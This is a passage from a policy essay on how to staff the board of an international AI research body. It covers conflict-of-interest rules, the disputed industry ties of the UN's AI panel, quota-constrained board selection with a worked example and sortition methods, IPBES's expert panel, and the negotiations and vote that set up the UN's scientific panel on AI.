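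Renewing disclosures every year matters more in AI than in most sciences because careers change fast. A professor with no commercial ties in January may have founded a company by June. Hiding a tie should carry a heavier penalty than having one, since a member who discloses late has also misled the people who cleared her.

### The reach of AI companies

These rules are harder to apply because AI companies employ so many of the leading researchers. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that roughly 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with about 20% in the early 2000s. They also found that companies had co-authored 38% of the papers at leading AI conferences, up from 22% in 2000. The boom that followed ChatGPT's release is unlikely to have lowered these figures. According to Stanford HAI, companies built nearly 90% of the notable AI models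 of 2024.

Researchers who stay in universities often depend on companies too, for grants, computing time or early access to models. The Commission's form covers any support, including support for the candidate's institution. Almost every AI professor at a large university would have something to declare, so a rule that excluded them all would leave very few people to appoint.

*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, a paper by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues more pessimistically that the Commission cannot "actively manage" conflicts on its panel, because AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It also warns that companies could get decisions overturned in court if the panel was not impartial, as happened in a case about medicines. A research body makes fewer decisions that a court could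 overturn, but industry funding of academics is just as much a problem for it.

### Whether to admit company and government employees

The main argument for admitting company scientists is that few people outside the companies have trained a frontier model, seen a run costing tens of millions of dollars fail, and had to decide whether to restart it. A board without that experience would have to accept the director's explanations. Excluding company scientists can also deprive poorer regions of good candidates, because a multinational's laboratory may be the best place in the country to do AI research. The UN panel's Ethiopian member, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya that works on public problems.

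Yet an employee of an AI company owes it loyalty, and often owns part of it. On an assessment panel, she might soften a paragraph about her employer, but her 39 colleagues could notice. On the board of a research body, she would help choose suppliers, rank projects for computing time and decide what to publish. She would also see confidential results. If the laboratory tests unreleased models from several companies, none of them will want a rival's chief scientist to read the reports. Recusal cannot solve this, because nearly every important decision would affect her employer or one of its competitors.

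The Commission barred current employees and contractors of AI providers from its panel and still filled all 60 places, which suggests that such exclusions need not leave too few candidates. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* reports that most members work in universities and the others in public bodies, independent research or civil society. One member, Brundage, used to work at OpenAI, so the panel has some recent experience of a frontier company. Companies can give their views in a separate Advisory Forum, whose 174 members come from industry, academia and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). However, an advisory panel does not have to run a laboratory, so it can manage with less engineering knowledge than a board that does.

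Such a rule needs careful wording. The European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the regulation that governs the panel, bars experts from having a contract with an AI provider "which could affect their independence". The call for applications left out the words about independence, so, read literally, it would have barred anyone who pays for a chatbot.

The rule on government employees should bar ministers, diplomats and officials who carry out a government's policy, because the council of states already gives them a place to speak. A ban on everyone with a public salary would needlessly exclude many good scientists at national laboratories, as well as professors at state universities in countries where they are civil servants. It would exclude Qinghua Lu, the UN panel's Australian member, because she works for CSIRO, her country's national science agency.

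Some people have ties to both companies and governments. Andrei Neznamov, the UN panel's Russian member, is a managing director at Sberbank, a bank majority-owned by the Russian state, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

On balance, the research body should exclude current employees and paid consultants of AI companies from its board but welcome people who have left, as Morse and colleagues recommended for the UN's expert committee. The industry council they proposed would meet the experts at least three times a year, because companies may share more information if the meetings are regular. The research body could also borrow engineers from companies for its working groups, where they would advise on a particular training run but not vote on the programme.

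A scientist on leave from a company should count as an employee if she has a job to return to. The body will lose some excellent candidates because of this rule, mainly mid-career scientists who would have to give up a large salary for a four-year term. Offering them a research post at the laboratory afterwards might persuade some to accept, but it would give them a reason to please the director. A year's pay at the end of the term would be safer.

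### The dispute over the UN panel's ties

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they applied, and it requires members to keep disclosing them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The resolution bars UN staff from membership but not employees of companies or governments, and it has no rule on recusal or on publishing the disclosures.

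In June 2026 Oweke noted in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that four of the panel's 40 members worked mainly for large US technology companies. Governments that disagreed about much else had wanted the panel to stay free of the industry's influence, but he doubted that it could. Oweke had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, so he knew what governments had wanted, though he was hardly neutral.

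Four members on the UN's own list fit his description. They work at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and the one at Salesforce is also a professor at Stanford. They are nationals of Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, while both of the panel's American members are university professors. A cap on nationality therefore does not limit the influence of one country's companies. The count omits companies elsewhere, such as Sberbank and Multiverse Computing, which the panel's Spanish member co-founded.

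Nobody disputes that the four have these jobs, but the UN has published little that would help to show whether the jobs affected the panel's work. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help to keep the panel's advice impartial. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. But Oweke notes that governments left the panel to write its own rules of procedure, whereas at the IPCC all member states decide on the conflict policy. In July Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the panel's first report. They stressed that this was not evidence of industry capture, and asked for published declarations and a standing committee with rules on recusal.

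In September 2026, Nafeez Ahmed alleged in Byline Times, a British news outlet, that the panel had ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. He also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. That acknowledgment is not a finding that any donor changed what the panel wrote.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) acknowledges four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar, disclosed an investment in the AI company Anthropic in April 2024, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest allegations* (2026). That outlet is conservative and was attacking a liberal newspaper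 with the same funder, but whether Omidyar invested is a question of fact. Tech Policy Press, which published Tucker and colleagues' criticism of the panel, discloses below their article that it has also received Omidyar grants.

The UN named its donors, as the resolution required, but Tucker and colleagues could find no amounts or conditions for the donations. Without these details, readers cannot tell a small gift for travel from a sum the panel depends on. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of conflicts of interest can undermine a report, however competent its authors are.

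A research body will take far more private money than the UN's panel does, so its conflict committee should examine donors as well as members. It should publish each gift's size and conditions before the board accepts it. Tucker and colleagues also suggest that donors pay into a common pool instead of funding particular work. At a laboratory that tests AI models, a common pool would prevent companies and investors from paying for tests of their own products.

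## Choosing a list that meets several requirements at once

After the conflict checks, the search committee may still have 200 qualified candidates for a board of 20. It has to compare whole lists of 20 rather than rank candidates individually and take the top 20, because much of what a board needs depends on the combination of members. A fourth expert on machine learning adds little to a board that already has three, and may take the seat of the only person who understands security.

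Repairing a ranked list by hand is unreliable. Replacing a man with a woman may leave a region without a member, and filling that gap may bring in a second person from the same university.

### The problem in symbols

Give each candidate *i* a merit score sᵢ, and let xᵢ be 1 if she is on the list and 0 if she is not. For a board of *k* members, the task is to:

- maximise Σ sᵢxᵢ, the total score of the people chosen,
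- with Σ xᵢ = k, so that the list fills every seat,
- and, for every category c, L_c ≤ (number of members in c) ≤ U_c.

L_c is the quota and U_c the cap for a category c, such as women, security specialists or employees of one university. One person can count towards several categories, so an African woman who works on security helps meet three quotas but takes only one seat.

*Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) studies rules of this kind, such as requiring a committee to be at least 40% women and at least 30% junior. It finds that some versions of the problem are NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. Ordinary optimisation software should still easily handle choosing 20 people from 200, because it can rule out huge numbers of the roughly 1.6 × 10²⁷ possible lists without examining each one. Agreeing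 on the scores and the rules will take the committee much longer than the calculation.

### Ten candidates for four seats

A small invented example shows what the rules do. Ten candidates compete for four seats, and raters have scored each out of 100.

| Candidate | Score | Region | Sex | Field | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | West | Man | Machine learning | University 1 |
| B | 94 | Asia-Pacific | Man | Machine learning | University 2 |
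| C | 92 | West | Man | Machine learning | University 1 |
| D | 91 | West | Woman | Security | University 3 |
| E | 86 | Asia-Pacific | Man | Security | University 4 |
| F | 83 | Asia-Pacific | Woman | Machine learning | University 2 |
| G | 82 | Latin America | Man | Machine learning | University 5 |
| H | 79 | Africa | Woman | Machine learning | University 3 |
| I | 74 | Africa | Man | Security | University 6 |
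| J | 70 | Latin America | Woman | Law | University 7 |

The founders have four rules. Each of the four regions gets one seat, at least two members must be women, no more than two may work on machine learning, and no two may share an employer. A board of the four highest scorers would break all four rules. The next table adds the rules one at a time.

| Rules in force | Best list | Total score | Lost at this step |
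|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D | 373 | – |
| Region | A, B, G, H | 351 | 22 |
| Region, sex | B, D, G, H | 346 | 5 |
| Region, sex, field | D, E, G, H | 338 | 8 |
| Region, sex, field, employer | A, E, H, J | 331 | 7 |

Candidate A has the highest score, but he loses his seat once the rule on sex applies, because replacing him with D adds a second woman with the smallest loss of score. He returns at the last step because D and H work at the same university. A committee that had ruled him out for good at the earlier step could not have found the best final list.

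The four rules together lower the total by 42 points, or 11%. Each rule's share of that reduction depends on the order in which the committee applies them. The rule on sex lowers the total by five points in the table, but would have lowered it by nine if the committee had applied it first. A fairer measure is how far the best total rises when the committee drops one rule and keeps the other three. Dropping the regional rule would add 25 points, the rule on sex 10, the rule on fields nine and the rule on employers seven.

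Suppose one government also asks that every member score at least 75. Eight of the ten candidates do, but no list can meet this requirement along with the others. It excludes candidates I and J, so H must take the African seat and G the Latin American one. Both work on machine learning, and the cap allows no more members from that field. The Western member must then come from another field, and the only such candidate is D, who shares an employer with H.

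The minimum score and the rules on region, field and employer cannot all be met at once. Relaxing any one of those four would produce a list, but dropping the quota for women, which someone would probably blame, would not. Software can find this out in a moment, whereas a committee working by hand might argue for weeks without discovering that no list meets every rule. The committee should therefore test its rules against the pool before it closes the call, while it can still look for more candidates.

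The founders should also decide in advance which rule to relax first if no list meets them all. *Electing a committee with dominance constraints* (2019) describes earlier research on finding the committee that comes closest when none meets every requirement. The founders would have to define "closest", because missing a region is a more serious failure than having two members from one large university. The employer rule is the best one to relax, since the conflict committee can manage some of the risk through recusal.

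### How far to trust the scores

The winning list scores 331. The runner-up, with 330, is D, F, G and I, so a single point decides all four seats.

No panel of raters is that precise. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 166 submitted papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43, and each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. A career may be easier to judge than a paper because there is more evidence, but raters also have to compare unlike things, such as a famous theorem and ten years of running a laboratory.

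Suppose a single rater is typically off by ten points and each score is the average of three raters. The average will typically be off by about six points (10 ÷ √3), and the difference between the total scores of two lists of four with no member in common will typically be off by about 16. A list that leads by one point is therefore only slightly more likely than the other to be the better list.

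Raters can also all err in the same direction, and averaging their scores does not remove that error. Relying on citation counts could cause this, because researchers tend to cite people they have met, and scientists in poorer countries have less money for conferences and more trouble getting visas. In a 2022 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Charles Gomez, Andrew Herman and Paolo Parigi compared the text of millions of papers with their citations and found that a few leading countries received more citations than others doing similar research. In AI, unequal access to large computers widens the gap further.

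A bias of this kind exaggerates how much regional rules lower a list's score. If it had taken five points from each of the four candidates from Africa and Latin America, correcting it would cut the first loss in the table from 22 points to 12. Raters should therefore read two or three works that each candidate has picked, and consider what she achieved with the resources she had. They should also treat lists within a few points of each other as tied. In the example, four lists score between 327 and 331, and each of the ten candidates appears on at least one.

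### Voting for a committee

The scores can come from votes instead of ratings. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, and with ten candidates a first place earns nine points and a last place none. In approval voting, each voter marks every candidate she finds acceptable. The winning committee is the one with the most points or approvals among those that meet the quotas and caps. *Electing a committee with dominance constraints* recounts that in 1990 Steven Brams and Richard Potthoff described their attempts to persuade an organisation to adopt such a system. The organisation wanted a committee balanced by both region and specialist skill, which is close to what an AI body would need.

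If seats go to the candidates with the most votes, a majority of voters can fill every seat the quotas leave open. For example, if six of the ten people on the search committee work on machine learning and approve the same candidates, those candidates will win nearly every contested seat. Quotas on candidates don't solve this, because voters from other regions may fill the African seat with someone whom African scientists ranked last.

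*DiRe Committee* (2021) deals with the problem by setting separate rules for candidates and for voters. One of its examples requires at least one member of each gender and, for each state, at least one member of the committee that the state's voters would have elected by themselves. A research body could similarly have each region's academies rank the candidates and give a seat to at least one of their favourites. That brings descriptive representation a little closer to substantive representation. But each extra rule can lower the merit of the board or make it impossible to find a list that meets them all, and the founders of a 20-seat board would have to choose which groups of voters to protect.

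Some requirements are conditional. *Committee Elections with Candidate Attribute Constraints* (2024) studies rules about logical relations between candidates' attributes rather than numbers of members. For instance, if a board includes someone whose group has a grant from a chip maker, it might also have to include a hardware expert without such a grant. A few such rules are useful, but a long list would be hard to explain to a candidate who narrowly missed a seat.

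The same paper cites a fast method by Haris Aziz that treats diversity rules as targets and tries to avoid "justified envy". A rejected candidate has justified envy if she could replace a lower-scoring member without making the list less balanced. In the example, B scores eight points more than E, who comes from the same region, but replacing E with B would put three machine-learning specialists on the list, so B's envy is not justified. The committee can explain this to B in one sentence, so checking for justified envy is a good final test of a list produced by any method.

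### Lotteries with quotas

Organisers of citizens' assemblies face a similar problem, but have no merit scores to consider. In these assemblies, randomly chosen members of the public discuss an issue and make recommendations. More than 40 organisations in over 25 countries run them, according to *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024). A plain lottery gives everyone the same chance but can leave out whole groups. For example, drawing four of the ten candidates at random would leave Africa without a member one time in three.

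Organisers therefore set quotas, but it is hard to meet them without treating some volunteers unfairly. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) found that the methods then in use, which built a panel one person at a time, did not guarantee volunteers any minimum chance of being chosen. People with an unusual combination of traits could have almost no chance.

Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published a solution in *Nature* in 2021. Their method works on complete panels:

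1. The organisers set the quotas, and a program searches for panels that meet them.
2. The program gives each panel a probability, chosen so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of selection has as high a chance as possible.
3. It then raises the next-lowest chance as far as it can, and so on. This goal is called leximin.
4. The organisers draw one panel according to the probabilities.

*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes a different goal: make the draw as random as the quotas allow, so that every panel meeting them is equally likely. Drawing groups at random until one meets the quotas would achieve this but would be far too slow for a real assembly, so the paper supplies a faster algorithm that gives the same result.

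The ten candidates show the difference. Only eight of the 210 possible lists satisfy all four original rules.

| Candidate | Chance if all eight lists are equally likely | Chance under leximin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 25% |
| B | 12.5% | 25% |
| C | 25% | 25% |
| D | 50% | 50% |
| E | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| F | 50% | 37.5% |
| G | 12.5% | 25% |
| H | 25% | 37.5% |
| I | 75% | 62.5% |
| J | 87.5% | 75% |

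Leximin doubles the chances of B and G, who each appear on only one valid list. The advantage of the more random draw is that the quotas determine every probability, leaving none for anyone to adjust. Leximin can leave some choice, as it does here, where several sets of probabilities would give the ten candidates the same chances.

Neither method gives everyone the 40% that a plain lottery would, because J's combination of traits is so useful. This creates a temptation to lie, since a machine learning expert with one paper on security could improve her odds by calling herself a security specialist. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) discusses an alternative goal, minimax, which keeps the highest chance as low as possible so that a false claim gains less. In the example, minimax would cap everyone's chance at 50%, but B's would fall to zero.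 Baharav and Flanigan look for a goal that avoids both problems. For a board of scientists, it is simpler to check each candidate's field against her publications.

The draw can be public. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) mentions later research on transparent ways to carry it out. For the ten candidates, 16 numbered balls would be enough, each standing for one list. Four balls would stand for D, F, G and I; four for B, D, I and J; three for A, E, H and J; three for C, E, H and J; one for A, F, I and J; and one for C, F, I and J. Anyone could check that A is on the list for four of the 16 balls.

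Any method also has to allow for people who withdraw. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose replacements in advance. If H withdrew from the highest-scoring list, candidate I would be the only other African available, and adding him would leave one woman. A is the only member of that list whom the committee could replace without breaking a rule. The search committee should therefore rerun the calculation without each proposed member in turn, and keep reserves for those who would be hardest to replace.

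A lottery makes sense for choosing among lists that the raters cannot reliably separate. It would be a poor way to choose a board from all qualified candidates, because it would ignore every difference in merit above the minimum. In the example, drawing one of the four best lists would yield a list at most four points below the best and give every candidate at least one chance in four, the highest minimum any lottery under these rules can offer. Larger pools will seldom give such a neat result, but they usually contain many lists with nearly equal scores. A public draw would also stop the search committee from using a meaningless one-point lead to favour its friends.

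### The biodiversity platform's expert panel

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), an assessment panel with 153 member states, has been trying to balance region, sex and discipline since 2013. Its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel has 25 members, who oversee the scientific work and select its reports' authors. According to IPBES's *Note on the nomination and selection process* (2025), governments propose candidates, each of the five UN regional groups nominates five of them, and the member states elect the panel, normally by consensus. The number per region is fixed, but the regional groups are only asked to take balance of sex and discipline into account.

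*IPBES and Biodiversity Expertise* (Montana and Borie, 2015) compares the first two panels. The later figures in the table come from an external review in *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025).

| Panel | Members from each region | Women | Members from outside the natural sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen in 2013 | 5 | 7 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
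| Chosen in 2015 | 5 | 9 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| In office in 2025 | 5 | 8 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

Panels have met the regional quota exactly but made almost no lasting progress on the other two aims. The figures for discipline need some caution because Montana and Borie classified people by their most recent university training, while the 2025 count uses "background". The platform's own list that year gave sociology as one member's expertise and environmental economics as another's. A looser definition would therefore give a higher number of social scientists for 2025, but still no more than a handful.

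Much of the imbalance between men and women was already present in the governments' proposals. In 2013, women made up 21% of the candidates (19 of 89) and 28% of those chosen. In 2015, they made up 33% of the candidates (29 of 87) and 36% of those chosen. Overall, the regional groups chose women at a slightly higher rate than men. Montana and Borie recommend bringing more women into the pool. They also note that only governments can propose candidates, so a scientist needs contacts in her government as well as a good record.

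Some candidate pools have been too small to balance. In the round that closed in early 2018, the platform had at one point received 35 proposals, according to the Ecosystem Services Partnership. Thirteen came from the Western group and only three from Asia-Pacific, which had five seats to fill. Latin America had five proposals for its five seats, which left no choice among candidates. The platform extended the deadline.

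The selection process makes this harder because each region picks its five members separately and nobody is responsible for the whole panel. In 2015, all six members from outside the natural sciences came from the two European groups. If four regions have chosen five women among their 20 members, the panel cannot be half women even if the fifth region chooses only women. Stott and colleagues suggest that regions discuss their choices step by step during the plenary session and share a summary of sex and expertise at each step. That would reveal a gap while there was still time to fill it, though the last region to decide might have to fill it alone.

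Choosing members from all the regions together would work better. IPBES already suggests that each regional group draw up a shortlist of five to ten people. If every group submitted ten, there would be about a trillion ways to take five from each, so a search committee could almost certainly find a strong panel with 12 or 13 women and several social scientists. But the regional groups would lose the final say over their own seats, and they may value that more than a balanced panel.

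That control may also help to avoid disputes. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 February 2026* (2026) records that the regions presented their nominees that day and the member states elected a new panel by acclamation. Its *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026) adds that observers were relieved, because geopolitical tensions were complicating elections in many other environmental bodies. At least 15 of the 25 seats had to go to new people because their holders had served the maximum of two terms. The new members include an economist, Stella Tsani, according to the National and Kapodistrian University of Athens' *Election of Associate Professor Stella Tsani to the Multidisciplinary Experts Panel*, but one economist is not enough evidence that the panel has become more balanced.

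Despite the imbalance, 83% of respondents to the survey by Stott and colleagues agreed that the panel oversaw scientific work appropriately. But most respondents were already involved with IPBES, and scientists whom governments never proposed would be less likely to answer. An AI research body that wants a balanced board should write numerical quotas for sex and field into its rules, as IPBES did for regions, and make one committee responsible for the complete slate.

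### What to publish

The search committee should publish the weight of each criterion and every quota and cap before it opens the call. It should also publish how close two lists' scores must be to count as tied, and the order in which it will relax the rules if no list can meet them all.

The committee should also publish statistics on the pool, broken down by region, sex and field, for everyone who applied, everyone who qualified, the shortlist and the final slate. A single total, like the one Xinhua reported for the UN's AI panel, shows how many people were interested but not where a group dropped out. If women are 20% of both the applicants and the slate, the call failed to reach them. The committee should explain the drop if women are 40% of the qualified candidates but only 20% of the slate. It should merge any category of fewer than five people with another so that readers cannot identify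 individuals.

IPBES publishes more than this. It posts every candidate's name, CV and nominating government online, so outsiders can compare the people chosen with those passed over. That suits a process in which governments nominate candidates, but a body that accepts individual applications should keep the names of rejected candidates confidential.

The committee should also explain its choice of the slate as a whole, perhaps in a page or two covering what each member adds, how many other lists came close, and how the committee chose among them. It should not publish individual scores. In the example, newspapers would call J the candidate who got in with 70 points, although every list within two points of the best includes either her or G, and the only valid list with G needs F and I, who score less than B and H. The committee can privately give rejected candidates their own scores and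 a short explanation. An outside auditor should receive the full data and the program, rerun the selection, and report publicly whether it produces the same list.

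## A worked case: how the UN chose its scientific panel on AI

Governments came closest to making these choices for the whole world when they set up the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They had to decide who would appoint its 40 experts, how to divide the seats among countries, and what candidates must disclose. It is an assessment panel, not a research body, and it cannot stop anyone from training a model. Governments still took 17 months to fill it, although they had less to fear from it than from a board that controls expensive computers.

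In September 2024, UN member states agreed to create the panel as part of the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital technology, and left its membership to later talks. Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, led those talks and wrote the drafts.

### What governments wanted

The hardest question was how large a role governments should have in the panel. The Group of 77 and China (G77), the bloc of developing countries for which Oweke negotiated, wanted something like the IPCC, the climate panel. In the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), delivered on 19 February, Iraq's delegation proposed that government representatives form a plenary and that states elect a small leadership group, the bureau, with fair regional representation. Independent scientists would do the assessments in working groups.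 The bloc also wanted the panel to commission studies where knowledge was lacking, particularly about developing countries, which would have made it slightly more like a research body.

Richer countries refused, and Oweke recalls that they "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". He describes his own side's request as "a tenuous link", through which governments would give administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts. The bloc's statements at the time asked for a stronger link than that, with a plenary that would elect the panel's leaders.

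Giving governments a role might have made them more willing to use the results. But Oweke notes that the IPCC takes six or seven years to produce each round of reports, and an AI panel that worked at that speed would describe systems that were no longer in use.

On 28 February the two ambassadors suggested a solution. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) proposed open nominations overseen by a selection committee, but did not specify who would choose the committee. The G77 rejected the committee on 14 March because it saw no need for one if states elected the bureau and scientists were chosen using published criteria.

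In its response to the first full draft, the International Chamber of Commerce asked for the panel to include scientists from the private sector, because many advances in AI come from there (ICC, 2025). It also asked for a plain statement that the panel would do no new research. Business did fairly well on both points, since the resolution confines the panel to existing research and does not bar company employees.

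### How the selection clause changed

The first full draft, of 19 March 2025, proposed two committees, each chosen in the way one side wanted. The Secretary-General would name 20 experts after inviting nominations from states, other interested groups and networks of AI specialists. The General Assembly would elect 40 advisers, with the seats shared equally among the five regional groups. The developing countries would have had the election they wanted, but only for the weaker committee. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a bulletin from a project that follows digital policy for civil-society groups, the 20 experts would have chosen the research areas, set up the working groups and overseen everything the panel published, while the 40 advisers would only have contributed.

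Neither committee would have had a government delegate. Morse and colleagues wanted states to hold the advisory seats, but the negotiators instead dropped the second committee.

Under the draft of 15 May, an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 people would have chosen a single panel of 40 members, although the G77 had rejected the selection committee. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), states would have nominated and elected ten of the committee's members, and the Secretary-General would have named the other ten. The elections would have taken place in a new Plenary on AI, a version of the plenary the G77 wanted. This subsidiary of the General Assembly would also have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work.

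Of all the drafts, this one came closest to a search committee that rival governments choose together. Its weakness was the even split, because the committee could not have agreed on a list if the ten elected members had voted one way and the Secretary-General's ten the other. The process would also have been slow, since the UN would have had to create a plenary and hold an election before anyone could consider candidates for the panel.

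Three weeks later, the draft of 4 June dropped both the committee and the plenary. Instead, the Secretary-General would run an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that had welcomed the appointment committee, called this "a clear regression" and the new process "more state-centric". The second description seems wrong, because states lost their plenary and their half of the committee, and the Secretary-General gained the influence they lost. Groups like Global Partners Digital did lose an independent check on the UN staff's influence over the final list.

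Global Partners Digital reported in mid-June that the G77 could not support the draft either, though the bloc's stated reasons had more to do with help for developing countries than with appointments. Every later version left the choice to the Secretary-General, and the negotiators argued about the limits on it.

| Text (2025) | Secretary-General's list | Most members allowed | Nominations from states | Disclosure of conflicts |
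|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | "Closed" | No limit | Due consideration, along with other nominations | Encouraged |
| 24 June | No longer called closed | Two per nationality | Due consideration, along with other nominations | Required |
| 17 July | No longer called closed | Two per affiliation | Not mentioned | Required |
| 26 August (adopted) | No longer called closed | Two per nationality and two per affiliation | Due consideration | Required |

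The March draft made disclosure of conflicts of interest compulsory. The UN General Assembly's draft of 4 June weakened this by only encouraging candidates to disclose, though it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The next draft, 20 days later, required disclosure but dropped those three adjectives. That was a good trade, because the candidates with the most to hide are the least likely to disclose it voluntarily.

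The caps on nationality and affiliation prevent different kinds of concentration. The UN General Assembly's July draft had no nationality cap, so the Secretary-General could have picked six Americans and six Chinese if he could still present the list as geographically balanced. Under the June text, which had no affiliation cap, a single company or university could have supplied members of several nationalities. The July draft also added a phrase about candidates from countries at "varying levels of technological development", perhaps to make up for the missing nationality cap, but it didn't set a number.

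Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) called the July version the final draft and put it under a "silence procedure", in which a text stands unless someone objects by a deadline, in this case 1 p.m. the next day. At least one government presumably objected, because the resolution the Assembly adopted almost six weeks later was different. The objection may not have concerned the panel, since according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), the most significant change was a softer plan for intergovernmental talks on AI governance.

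The final clause restored the nationality cap and the states' nominations, but not the earlier reference to "other nominations". The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August. The G77 joined the consensus, but recalled in its statement that day that it had stressed "meaningful participation in nomination processes". "Due consideration" gives states only weak participation, since the Secretary-General can consider a government's candidate and choose someone else. States could also vote on the list, but they had no plenary, no bureau to elect and no say over individual names.

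### The call and the review

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Candidates filled in an online form and emailed a CV of up to three pages. The United Nations reports that the roughly 2,600 applications came from more than 140 countries. About one applicant in 65 got a seat, and more than 100 of those countries had no one on the panel.

According to *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, Secretary-General António Guterres's statement on the appointments, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards; the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies; and UNESCO, the organisation for education, science and culture. Guterres called their review independent. It was independent of governments and companies, but all three bodies belong to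 the UN system and now supply staff to the panel's secretariat, so the reviewers had an interest in whom they would be working with.

Governments had tried to limit the involvement of the UN's own offices. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for work on AI and lobby governments for it, and that member states were unwilling to let the digital office run the secretariat alone. In the resolution, governments instead asked for support from across the UN. But the digital office and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the secretariat. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the panel's findings do not need UN approval.

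The UN listed the criteria in its call, but its published explanation of the selection includes no weights for them, no shortlist, and no count of how many of the 40 members governments had nominated. An applicant from Kenya or Argentina, neither of which has a member, cannot tell whether other candidates were stronger or their country was left out to balance the regions.

Guterres announced the 40 names on 4 February 2026, according to IISD (2026). The Assembly voted eight days later. That gave foreign ministries enough time to look up the candidates but hardly enough to investigate them, and the resolution provided no period for public comment.

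### The vote

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the AI panel on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, after the United States requested a recorded vote. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Appointments like these often pass without a vote. Earlier in the same meeting, the Assembly appointed two people to a UN inspection unit, one of them an American, and no one requested a vote.

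The United States mostly argued against having such a panel at all. Its delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* quotes her as saying that her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. The panel can only publish assessments, so it has no authority over AI.

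Lovelace also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. This was the only American objection that a better procedure could have addressed, and it had some merit, since the UN published little about the review. But it probably didn't decide the American vote, because the United States voted no even though the list included two of its nationals, the most the rules allow.

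Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. The Ukrainian delegate expressed "serious reservations" about him, citing his links to Russian institutions and a possible conflict of interest. According to the UN's summary, the delegate said Neznamov managed a leading state-owned bank. Neznamov does work at Sberbank, the bank that worried Ukraine, but in a less senior position than that description suggests.

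Because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, Ukraine could not vote against Neznamov alone. It abstained on the whole list, but on the same day it joined a European Union statement welcoming the panel. Voting on a single list protects each candidate from a campaign by a hostile government, but it also leaves a government with a serious complaint about one candidate no way to test whether other governments share it.

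The remaining speakers accepted the list and turned to what the panel should do:

- China asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment, as a "core issue", and to reflect the needs of countries in different regions and at different stages of development.
- The G77 backed the Secretary-General's list, acknowledged his efforts to spread the seats geographically, and regretted that anyone had called a vote.
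- The United Kingdom said that the panel's legitimacy depended on trust in its independence and rigour. It urged the members to "agree between themselves" how to write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed.

The G77 supported the Secretary-General's list even though it had asked for elections a year earlier. Nationals of its countries hold 19 of the 40 seats, and most governments seem to have cared more about who was on the list than about who had drawn it up.

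### The members by region

The 40 members come from 37 countries, according to the official list. China, Germany and the United States have two each. By UN regional group, 15 members are from the Western group, ten from Asia-Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. This count includes the United States, Israel and Türkiye in the Western group.

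The table compares this with how the seat formulas discussed earlier would divide 40 seats, using the same population and research figures and the method of largest remainders. The last column shows how many seats would have to move to another region.

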